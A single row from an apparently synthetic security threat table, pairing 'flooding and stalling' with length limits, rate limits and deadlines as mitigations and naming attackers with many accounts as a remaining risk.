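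| Flooding and stalling | Length and rate limits, deadlines | Attackers with many accounts |
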